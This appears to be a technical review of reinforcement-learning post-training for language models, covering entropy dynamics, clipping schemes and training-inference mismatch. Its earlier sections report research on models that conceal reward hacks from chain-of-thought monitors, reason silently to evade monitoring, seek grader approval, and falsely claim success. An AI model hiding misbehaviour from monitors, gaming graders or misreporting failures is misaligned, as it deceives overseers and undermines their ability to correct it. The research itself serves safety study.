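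Training against a monitor or grader that reads the reasoning has led to concealment. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a safety card on a small Google run in which the share of reward hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Korbak and colleagues think that some process supervision, which scores the reasoning itself, might make models reason more safely. They also think a developer could justify a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large improvement in behaviour.

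### Checking a step without punishing a disclosure

The two arguments conflict less if developers separate whether a step is valid from what a thought reveals. A line of algebra that divides by zero is wrong whatever the model intends, and marking it wrong gives the model no reason to hide an intention. But if developers penalize the thought "I could hard-code the expected outputs", the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the plan or by leaving it out of the text, and the reward does not distinguish between the two.

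But the separation is incomplete. Korbak and colleagues list rewarding valid steps among the pressures that could make reasoning less faithful. A model could reach an answer another way and then write a derivation that scores well, much as policies have learned to exploit process reward models. A developer who scores validity could also unintentionally train a model to stop admitting guesses, because "I can't prove this, so I'll guess" isn't a sound mathematical step, even though it is useful to an overseer.

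Scored work is easier to separate from unscored thinking when the work being checked is in the answer. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier grades the finished proof and gives no score to the thinking before it. This is close to Ought's proposal, which was about visible pieces of work with clear roles, not a model's rough notes. Grading the proof still puts indirect pressure on the thinking, because the same weights produce both. On-policy distillation doesn't separate the two, because the teacher scores every token of the thinking, so the student's candour probably depends on the teacher's.

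Developers already train many reasoning models, including MAI-Thinking-1, with rewards that depend on the language or length of their chains of thought. A language reward may help people read the reasoning, but a length penalty may remove steps that a monitor needs.

Another option is to reward reasoning for being informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards mutual information, a measure of how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the model's own output. For a problem *q*, chain *C* and output *Y*, the standard definition is

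$$I(C;Y\mid q)=H(Y\mid q)-H(Y\mid C,q)$$

where *H* is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model hard-codes its program half the time and the problem gives no clue about when. The uncertainty about that choice is one bit. A chain that always reveals the choice supplies the whole bit, and one that never does supplies none.

The objective needs no labels or monitor, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case because training had compressed the reasoning. Monitorability improved in all three. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion.

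### Why unscored reasoning can still become harder to monitor

OpenAI accidentally gave some graders access to chains of thought during reinforcement learning, although its policy is to avoid this. The affected models included GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* points out that training runs are very large, so an influence on the grader too small for OpenAI's tests to detect could still substantially damage the model's monitorability.

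Factors other than grading the reasoning can also affect how easily a chain of thought can be monitored. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by models. They used two indirect measures. The first is how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, which bears on the necessity argument because a model that can reason silently need not write its plans down. The second is controllability, or how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request, which might let it keep incriminating thoughts out of the text.

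Reasoning without a chain of thought improved as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

Better pre-training lowers perplexity, so this threat to monitoring grows even if developers never score a chain of thought. Some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and text written by models could increase controllability.

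That last finding complicates an earlier one from March 2026, when OpenAI reported that controllability was low in leading models and fell quickly with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Post-training evidently does not always change controllability in the same direction.

Wang, Low and colleagues call both measures imperfect, and neither is the rate at which a monitor catches misbehaviour. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and six monitoring tests, in which a monitor had to predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning without seeing its final answer. The correlation depended on the kind of control and the monitoring test used. The Wang study is therefore good evidence that leaving reasoning unscored is not enough to keep it monitorable, but it doesn't show how much less misbehaviour a developer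 would detect.

More direct tests also show a decline in monitorability. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times and so can calculate for longer between written tokens (draganover, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute likewise found in pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

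The outcome reward may also affect whether reasoning can be monitored. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies rewards that measure the wrong thing as a separate cause of unmonitorable reasoning. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that training with verifiable rewards can align reasoning with behaviour without an extra objective. Both could be right if training favours honest reasoning when the check is sound but shortcuts when the check is flawed.

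### Whether models learn to please the grader

A model trained with outcome rewards may also learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of the task, which is called reward-seeking. This differs from reward hacking, because a reward-seeker may behave well if it believes the grader would notice cheating, and a model can learn a cheating trick without any notion of a grader.

Reading the chain of thought is an unreliable way to detect it, since a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured behaviour instead. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception and related risks. They changed what a model believed by training it further on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, these documents established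 that graders reward a feature *f*, such as a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority prefers its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

and the other authority disagrees with the grader in both terms. If the first copy uses the feature in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero. The opposing authority is essential to the design. Without it, a model might adopt the grader's preferred style simply because it infers that users want the same thing.

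The team applied the test to several checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small and changed comparatively little. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but could not finish the task without it. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

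To check the measure, the researchers used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap on the loop-writing feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The measure clearly responds to this training, though the unmodified model's gap was already well above zero. A second reward-hacking model, built on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller change.

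Højmark and colleagues show that a model can become more sensitive to a grader's preferences over a reinforcement learning run. They had no matching run that rewarded individual steps, so they do not show that rewarding only outcomes is the cause. A model that acts on its grader's preferences would presumably do the same if the grader scored steps. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, but did not find it.

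### Which habits training strengthens

Why would such a tendency grow in one run and not in another? A rule in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives part of an answer. If a behaviour appears in a fraction *f* of rollouts and those rollouts have an average advantage of Ā, each batch under GRPO changes the behaviour's log-weight *w*, which determines how common it is, by

$$\Delta w=\kappa\eta\, f\,\bar A$$

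where κη is a constant for the training recipe. A behaviour has to be both reasonably common and profitable to spread quickly. At the same average advantage, one that appears in 20% of rollouts grows 20 times as fast at first as one that appears in 1%.

Suppose a model has a trick for one kind of task, which it uses in 10% of attempts, and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, which it uses in 1%. If both earn the same reward and training covers only that task, the trick grows ten times as fast as the habit. If training instead covers 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick, any one trick appears in only 0.1% of all attempts. The general habit still appears in 1%, so it grows ten times as fast as any one trick.

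Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a fuller framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. A toy model of reward-seeking in *Physics of RL* leads to the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that sufficiently diverse training can make it dominant even if it is very rare at first.

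If real training works the same way, this is a concern for developers, who vary their training tasks to get general skills. But a theory of how traits spread does not show that a particular model seeks reward. Nor does it show that outcome rewards are worse than step rewards, since both strengthen whatever habits earn them.

### Whether models admit failure

An outcome reward does not depend on how a model reports a wrong answer. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to a habit that the reward does not score. Their main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 24 by multiplying 1, 2, 3 and 4. They first fine-tuned small models to acknowledge failed attempts, then trained them for 300 steps with GRPO on correctness alone, and repeated the process many times.

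The table gives the lowest and highest results. The 32-billion-parameter model had no fine-tuning on failure reports, and the prompt asked for them instead.

| Model | Runs | Failures the model disclosed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 25.7% to 90.3% | 34.0% to 49.0% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 7.2% to 90.3% | 37.5% to 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8 | 5.6% to 62.8% | 30.2% to 61.9% |

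For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of disclosure across runs was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. Average disclosure fell only slightly, from 67.7% before reinforcement learning to 62.8% after it, with ten runs ending above the starting level and ten below. Outcome-only training therefore made the models' honesty unpredictable rather than consistently lower, so a developer who measures it in one run learns little about the next. In the same 20 runs, models falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of their completed failures.

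Tiny differences in training changed disclosure. Feng and colleagues kept the random seed and the data fixed and changed only how the software divided each batch for processing, which alters rounding. Across six such settings, disclosure ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. In another test, they restarted training ten times from one saved state at step 150 and changed only the randomness of later rollouts. Disclosure ended between 11.2% and 88.0%, although this was the widest spread in eight such tests.

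Credit assignment contributes to the problem. An admission of failure appears only in wrong rollouts, so GRPO makes it less likely when a group contains both right and wrong answers. A claim of success can also appear in correct rollouts, which GRPO reinforces. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting admissions from this penalty raised disclosure by 19 percentage points on average. Larger tests, with up to 20 pairs, did not show that the exemption reliably made runs more alike.

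The instability also affects habits unrelated to honesty when they lack a clear rule. The researchers taught models to write "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when, and after reinforcement learning the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of responses, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

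The study didn't compare its results with step rewards, and most of its models were far smaller than those that companies deploy. Still, it suggests that developers who want honest reports need to train for them or at least protect them. Feng and colleagues tried to protect them by penalising drift from the starting policy, but only on wrong answers in the correct format. This made disclosure much more consistent across runs. It also led the 1.5-billion-parameter models to solve fewer problems and the 7-billion-parameter models to solve slightly more. The penalty doesn't depend on what a response reveals, so it can only preserve the reporting habits, good or bad, that a model had before reinforcement learning.

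## How the policy update becomes unstable

Small differences in training, such as the changes in rounding that Feng and colleagues tested, can grow large because the policy generates the rollouts it is trained on. Unlike in ordinary supervised training, a bad update changes the next batch of data, which then determines the next update.

This loop can lead the policy to put so much probability on one token at each step that its attempts are nearly identical, or to spread probability over so many tokens that its text becomes incoherent. Either can happen even when the software computes every probability exactly.

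### Why exploration dies out

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

where *a* runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if one token is certain, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and about 0.3 if one token has a 91% chance and another 9%. Researchers usually report the average over all positions in the rollouts.

Entropy tends to fall during training. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. The share of positions at which a single token had a probability of at least 90% rose from 78% at the start to 92% after 360 steps.

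*CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the reason. For a small update at one position, the change in entropy is roughly

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\;\pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

where η is the learning rate and *A*(*a*) is the advantage of choosing token *a*. Entropy falls when the likely tokens are also the better ones. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and advantages of +0.5 and −2. The covariance is about 0.18, so entropy falls by 0.18η. If the rare token is better, with an advantage of +2 against −0.5, entropy rises by the same amount.

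A pre-trained model's likely tokens are usually the better ones, so the first case is more common. Some of the narrowing is learning, since a model should give high probability to a step it has learned is right. But high confidence also keeps the policy from trying alternatives. If it tries a method once in 1,000 attempts, the method appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16, so training has little chance to reinforce it even if it works better. *Tricks or Traps?*, a comparison of training techniques from Alibaba and several universities, describes this as a feedback loop in which lower entropy reduces exploration and training then reinforces the already likely patterns even more.

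### The fitted relation between entropy and reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found the same pattern in many runs that had no protection against it. They used eleven open models from four families and three training algorithms. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the policies made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The score *R* on held-out problems closely followed

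$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where the researchers fit *a* and *b* to the data. For illustration, let *a* be 0.3 and *b* be 0.9. A policy with an entropy of 0.7 then scores about 30%, and one with an entropy of 0.1 scores 57%. Using up the remaining entropy would add only three points, because the formula sets a ceiling of *b* − *a*, or 60%.

*The Entropy Mechanism* interprets this to mean that the policy gains reward by using up entropy until none is left. The fit alone doesn't establish that, since entropy falls and scores rise over the same period in any successful run. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites conflicting evidence, including experiments in which performance improved when researchers deliberately minimised entropy. It also notes that training should raise entropy when the correct answers are the less likely ones.

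Two remedies from Cui, Zhang and colleagues show that the ceiling can be raised. Clip-Cov blocks updates for tokens with a high covariance, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the method in an open training library's documentation, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary GRPO did once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. It also raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 45.8% to 52.2%. On GRPO's curve, more entropy would have meant a lower score. The formula therefore describes training without intervention, not a fixed limit on what a model can learn.

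In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, Clip-Cov slowed some collapses but did not prevent them. One run with Clip-Cov did well early, but its responses later became too short. Another run, without Clip-Cov, kept its entropy, but its accuracy zigzagged because the exploration had no direction. Besides reducing exploration, low entropy is also a problem for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence predicts whether it is right. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the models whose entropy collapsed most had the worst calibration.

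### How clipping itself changes entropy

The limits on the importance ratio also affect entropy, whatever the reward. A token's probability can rise by at most 11% from 0.9, so its ratio never reaches an upper limit of 1.2. That limit lowers entropy because it holds back only less likely tokens. The lower limit raises entropy because it stops one batch from pushing an unlikely token's probability too far down.

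Park and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified policy in which one token dominates at each position. They then trained real models on random rewards, which give the model nothing to learn. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, entropy still fell in models from three families. In a matched test with real rewards, adding the upper limit to a single update lowered entropy by 0.0016, while adding the lower limit raised it by 0.0005.

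They also removed one limit at a time while training a 7-billion-parameter model, with three runs for each setting. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Limits on the ratio | Accuracy on one attempt | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| no upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| no lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Removing the upper limit gave the policy more variety but barely changed its accuracy on a single attempt. Results also varied more across runs, with the standard deviation of the 32-attempt score on MATH-500 rising from 1.2 to 11.3 percentage points.

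### When entropy explodes

More entropy is not always better. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, studied runs in which the reward suddenly collapsed, and found that entropy rose sharply each time. They estimate how an update on one sampled token *s*, with probability *p*ₛ, changes the entropy at its position:

$$\widehat{\Delta H}=-\eta\rho A\Big[p_s\log p_s-\sum_j p_j^2\log p_j+H\Big(p_s-\sum_j p_j^2\Big)\Big]$$

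Here ρ is the importance ratio and *j* runs over the vocabulary. For the two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 1 and an advantage of plus or minus 1, the formula gives these changes:

| Sampled token | In a correct rollout | In a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| likely (0.8) | −0.09η | +0.09η |
| rare (0.2) | +0.35η | −0.35η |

Entropy rises when training rewards rare tokens or penalises likely ones. A looser upper limit lets the rare tokens in correct rollouts gain more probability from each batch. Some of these tokens helped produce the correct answer, but others are stray words that had nothing to do with it. As stray words become more common, the policy continues from stranger text, where its predictions are less certain, so it samples more rare tokens.

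The researchers tested this with two 4-billion-parameter models on three datasets, using settings known to make training collapse. They used each batch of rollouts for four updates. Discarding updates that would raise entropy by more than a set amount kept training stable for the whole experiment in all four model and dataset combinations they tried. Also discarding updates that would strongly lower entropy made training collapse sooner than with no filter. With Gemma3-4B on MATH-500, for example, the unfiltered run collapsed after about 500 steps and the run with both filters after about 250. The benefit of the first filter therefore didn't come merely from training on less data.

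These results are consistent with the slow narrowing of the policy described in *The Entropy Mechanism*. A policy with too little entropy stops improving, while a sudden rise in entropy can destroy what it has learned. Developers have to prevent both, and YSS and colleagues do not settle how to do so without tuning settings for each run.

### The cases that clipping leaves open

GRPO's clipping doesn't limit every large change. The objective takes the smaller of two quantities, ρ*A* and the same product with the ratio clipped. A token stops contributing only when the clipped version is smaller, which happens in two of the four combinations:

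| | Ratio above 1 + ε | Ratio below 1 − ε |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | clipped, no further push | not clipped |
| Negative advantage | not clipped | clipped, no further push |

PPO leaves the other two cases unclipped by design. If a token in a wrong rollout has become more likely since the policy generated it, its probability has moved in the wrong direction, and the objective should be able to push it back. The same applies to a token in a correct rollout that has become less likely.

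The two open cases carry very different risks because a token's contribution to the gradient, ρ*A*∇log π, grows with the ratio ρ. The ratio lies between 0 and 1 when the advantage is positive and the ratio is falling, but it has no upper limit when the advantage is negative and the ratio is rising.

Suppose the policy generated a token with a probability of 0.001 in the only wrong rollout of a group of 16, so its advantage is −3.87. Updates from other rollouts then change the shared weights and raise the token's probability to 0.1, which makes its ratio 100. With ε = 0.2, the unclipped term is −387 and the clipped term is about −4.6, and the objective takes the lower one, −387. The token now counts 100 times as much as a token in the same rollout whose probability hasn't changed. One such token may do little harm in a batch of millions, but a token whose probability rises from one in ten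 million to 0.1 has a ratio of a million and can dominate the update.

Microsoft AI found that these open cases sometimes led to catastrophic spikes in the size of the gradient. A known fix, dual clipping, adds a second limit. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets this limit at a ratio of 3 for negative advantages. Above that ratio the objective is flat, so the token from the example would contribute nothing to the gradient.

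### Raising the bound, averaging the ratio or capping the weight

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses low entropy by giving the ratio separate limits:

$$\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\;1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\;1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}),\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{low}}=0.2,\quad \varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28$$

A token with a probability of 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128, instead of 0.012, before training stops pushing it up. The difference is tiny in one batch but compounds over many. If the token reached its limit in ten batches in a row, its probability would be about 0.12 instead of 0.06. The lower limit stays at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

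With this higher limit and several other changes, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The higher limit kept entropy up, but when the team added the changes one by one, it raised the score by only two points, from 36% to 38%. Replacing the groups that gave no training signal added eight points. In verl's comparison, a higher upper limit raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 21.8% to 35.6% but lowered its MATH-500 score from 84.2% to 77.2%.

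Alibaba's Qwen team changed the ratio itself. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that GRPO misuses importance ratios. Such ratios correct for a difference between two policies only on average over many samples, while GRPO has a single sampled token at each position. The ratios therefore add noise, which builds up over long responses. Since the reward belongs to the whole response, they give the response a single ratio:

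$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 100 and the rest are unchanged, the mean is only 1.0046. In a wrong response, every token gets a weight of 1.0046, including the one whose own ratio is 100. The limits are correspondingly tight, at 0.9997 and 1.0004 in the team's main experiment, so a correct response with a mean of 1.0046 would contribute nothing to the update.

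The method, called GSPO, discarded about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO but trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model more efficiently. Such models are harder to train with token-level ratios because roughly 10% of the experts that process a given rollout change after a single update, which can make individual token probabilities jump. GRPO needed a workaround that stored the old choice of experts and reused it in training, while GSPO did not.

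The theoretical argument for GSPO is weaker than its results. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same kind of model with GSPO's clipping but without its ratios as weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. GSPO's benefit seems to come from dropping whole responses that have drifted too far, not from a better correction. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that one ratio per response blurs the differences between tokens, and that tight limits can slow learning.

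The company MiniMax (2025) went the other way and kept every token. While training MiniMax-M1, a model with 456 billion parameters, it found that GRPO failed to encourage long reasoning. Words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often open a new line of thought, were rare in the base model. The first update on a batch could push their ratios past the upper limit, and they then contributed nothing to the rest of the batch's 16 rounds of updates. DAPO's higher limit helped less in this setting. MiniMax's method, CISPO, instead gives each token the objective

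$$\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho,c)\big)\,A\,\log\pi_\theta$$

where *c* is the cap and sg means that the software treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. A token with a ratio above *c* still contributes, but with a weight of *c*. The cap applies to negative advantages as well, so it also prevents the spikes.

In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps. But the capped weights make the gradient slightly biased, and CISPO never stops updating a token, however far its probability has moved. If a token's advantage is positive, CISPO keeps raising its probability even after it has tripled.

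### MAI-Thinking-1's entropy controller

The right upper limit can change during a run. Microsoft AI found that entropy exploded if the limit was too high and collapsed if it was too low, so it let the software adjust the limit after every step. The ratio's limits are

$$1-\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}+k$$

With ε = 0.6, the lower limit is 0.4 and the upper limit is 2.5 + *k*. At *k* = 0, a token's probability can rise or fall by up to a factor of 2.5. These limits are far looser than DAPO's, probably because some of Microsoft's rollouts are up to 40 updates old, so their ratios are more spread out.

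After each step, the software estimates the policy's entropy *Ĥ* and updates *k*:

$$k\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(k+0.25\,\mathrm{sign}(0.3-\hat H),\;0,\;2.5\big)$$

If entropy is 0.25, below the target of 0.3, *k* rises by 0.25 and the upper limit goes from 2.5 to 2.75. Ten low readings in a row raise the limit to its maximum of 5. In a correct rollout, a token whose probability started at 0.01 can then reach 0.05, instead of 0.025, before the update stops raising it. When entropy exceeds 0.3, *k* falls at the same rate. Only the direction of the error matters, so an entropy of 0.29 has the same effect as one of 0.05.

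A separate limit caps the ratio at 50 in all cases, including the two that GRPO does not limit. The table compares the weight that each method gives a token, before multiplying by the advantage. Developers tune the cap in CISPO, and the table assumes a value of 2.

| Rollout and ratio | GRPO | DAPO | CISPO | MAI-Thinking-1 at *k* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct, 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
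| correct, 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 (3 if *k* exceeds 0.5) |
| wrong, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| wrong, 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| wrong, 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 0 |

MAI-Thinking-1's outer limit removes only the most extreme tokens. In a wrong rollout, a token with a ratio of 20 still counts 20 times as much as a token whose probability hasn't changed.

Microsoft AI shows how the controller behaved over 800 steps of a run with the same target but a maximum *k* of 1. The controller lowered *k* whenever entropy exceeded 0.3 and raised it otherwise, which kept entropy under control. The more common approach of adding a reward for entropy to the objective did worse in the company's tests. The outer limit led to fewer gradient spikes and steadier progress. The company gives no scores from matched runs without these two changes, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the model's final performance.

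The controller also can't reduce entropy any further once the upper limit reaches 2.5, which is its minimum because *k* can't go below zero. It would not stop a rise in entropy caused by penalties on likely tokens, because the upper limit doesn't affect those penalties.

### How far the remedies generalise

Most of these methods come from teams that tested them on their own models and data, and the teams' recommendations often conflict. *Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several common techniques separately in the same software. The tests used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, including both base models and versions trained further to follow instructions. The easy, medium and hard training sets had 5,000 problems each, and the standard limit on response length was 8,192 tokens.

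DAPO's higher upper limit had little effect on the entropy of the base models and sometimes made the models worse. In the instruction-trained models, it slowed the fall in entropy and improved scores. The best setting for these models depended on their size, with ε_high working best at 0.32, the highest value tested, for the 4-billion-parameter model and at 0.28 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

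The tokens affected by clipping in the study may also help explain why the limit matters. With ε_high at 0.2, clipping most often affected connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can turn the reasoning in a new direction. At 0.28, it mostly affected common function words such as "is" and "the". This agrees with MiniMax's observation about "However" and "Wait".

GRPO can also become unstable because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Liu and colleagues found that this division inflated the gradients and destabilised training on easy problems, where nearly all attempts succeed and the standard deviation is small. Removing the division made little difference on hard problems, where rewards varied more.

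Their own recipe, Lite PPO, makes only two changes to a plain PPO loss without a critic. The first replaces the group's standard deviation with that of the whole batch, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, writes as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}_{\text{group}}}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}}$$

If half the rollouts in a batch are correct, the batch's standard deviation is 0.5. The lone success in a group of 16 then gets an advantage of +1.88 instead of +3.87. The second change averages the loss over all tokens in the batch, so each token counts equally regardless of the response's length. The original GRPO averages within each response first, which weakens the penalty on each token of a long, repetitive failed response.

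Lite PPO beat both GRPO and DAPO on the average of six mathematics benchmarks, so many of DAPO's techniques were unnecessary in this setting. Lite PPO's second change, averaging the loss over tokens, helped the base models, but the instruction-trained 8-billion-parameter model generally did better with the original version. These experiments also do not show that two changes would be enough for a mixture of experts with hundreds of billions of parameters and rollouts of 128,000 tokens, where extreme ratios are more likely.

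*Magistral* (2025), a report from Mistral AI, found no significant difference between three ways of normalising advantages, including no normalisation. This need not contradict *Tricks or Traps?*, where the choice mattered mainly on easy problems. *Magistral* also tested how many updates to make from each batch. With a 3-billion-parameter model and 8,192 rollouts per batch, performance declined when the team split the batch into more than two portions, whereas DeepSeek and DAPO both used 16 portions.

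Fewer updates per batch keep the ratios closer to 1 and reduce the need for clipping. With a single update on fresh rollouts, every ratio is 1, apart from numerical error. Entropy can still collapse, because likely tokens still tend to have higher advantages. Training also takes longer. A developer who replaces one batch of 8,192 rollouts and 16 updates with 16 batches of 512 and one update each generates no more text, but if generation and training alternate, training has to wait for the longest rollout in a batch 16 times instead of once.

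## When the generating and training software disagree

If a developer makes only one update from each batch of fresh rollouts, every importance ratio should equal 1. In large runs, the ratios differ from 1 because one program generates the rollouts and another trains on them, and the two give the same token slightly different probabilities. This training-inference mismatch is tiny for most tokens, but it has ended runs that were still improving.

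### Where the difference comes from

Generation and training use hardware differently. A model writes its tokens one after another, so generation programs such as vLLM and SGLang extend many unfinished rollouts together. Training starts from finished text, so programs such as Megatron and FSDP process every position of a rollout at once. They also compute gradients, which generation doesn't require. Developers use a specialised program for each job because generation takes most of the computing power and would be slow in a training program.

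Both programs load the same weights and follow the same mathematics, but computers round their results, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a four-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Sixteen-bit formats round much more finely, but a token's probability depends on billions of rounded operations.

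The order of operations differs mainly because the two programs use different kernels, the small routines that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip. Even a single kernel may divide its work differently when the batch size changes, so a token's probability can depend on what else the chip is processing. The programs also split the model across chips differently, which changes how partial sums combine. And some developers generate in 8-bit precision to save time and memory but train in 16-bit.

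*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows the effect in one sentence from an 8-billion-parameter model. The generating program wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The training program gave most of these words almost the same probability. After "states", however, its most likely next token was a colon and a line break instead of "that". In training runs with a smaller model, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest in a batch could reach about 1, meaning one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability the other did.

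### How small errors compound

The ratio for a whole rollout is the product of its token ratios, so the errors in log-probability add up. If the errors are independent and each have standard deviation σ, their sum over *T* tokens has standard deviation σ√*T*. The table uses σ = 0.01, or about 1% per token.

| Rollout length | Standard deviation of the summed error | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
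| 1,000 tokens | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| 32,000 tokens | 1.79 | 6 |
| 128,000 tokens | 3.58 | 36 |

Over 128,000 tokens, the errors typically combine to change the ratio of the whole rollout by a factor of 36, although hardly any token is off by more than 3%. Errors that tend to go in the same direction would add up faster, in proportion to the length instead of its square root.

### Why mixtures of experts disagree more

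In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router scores the experts at each expert layer and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for the last of these places, a rounding error can change which one is selected. The token then passes through a different sub-network, so a tiny numerical difference becomes a large difference in the output.

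Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the generating and training software route tokens to different experts. They had a 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then ran the roughly 20 million resulting tokens through Megatron with the same weights. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

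The KL divergence between the two programs, averaged over tokens, was 0.0015 for this model and 0.0006 for an 8-billion-parameter model without experts. For small errors, the divergence is about half the mean squared error in log-probability, so these figures correspond to errors of roughly 0.055 and 0.036 per token. The 0.01 in the table above is therefore optimistic. The gap between the models was wider for large errors. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of 2 between the two programs were about ten times as common in the model with experts.

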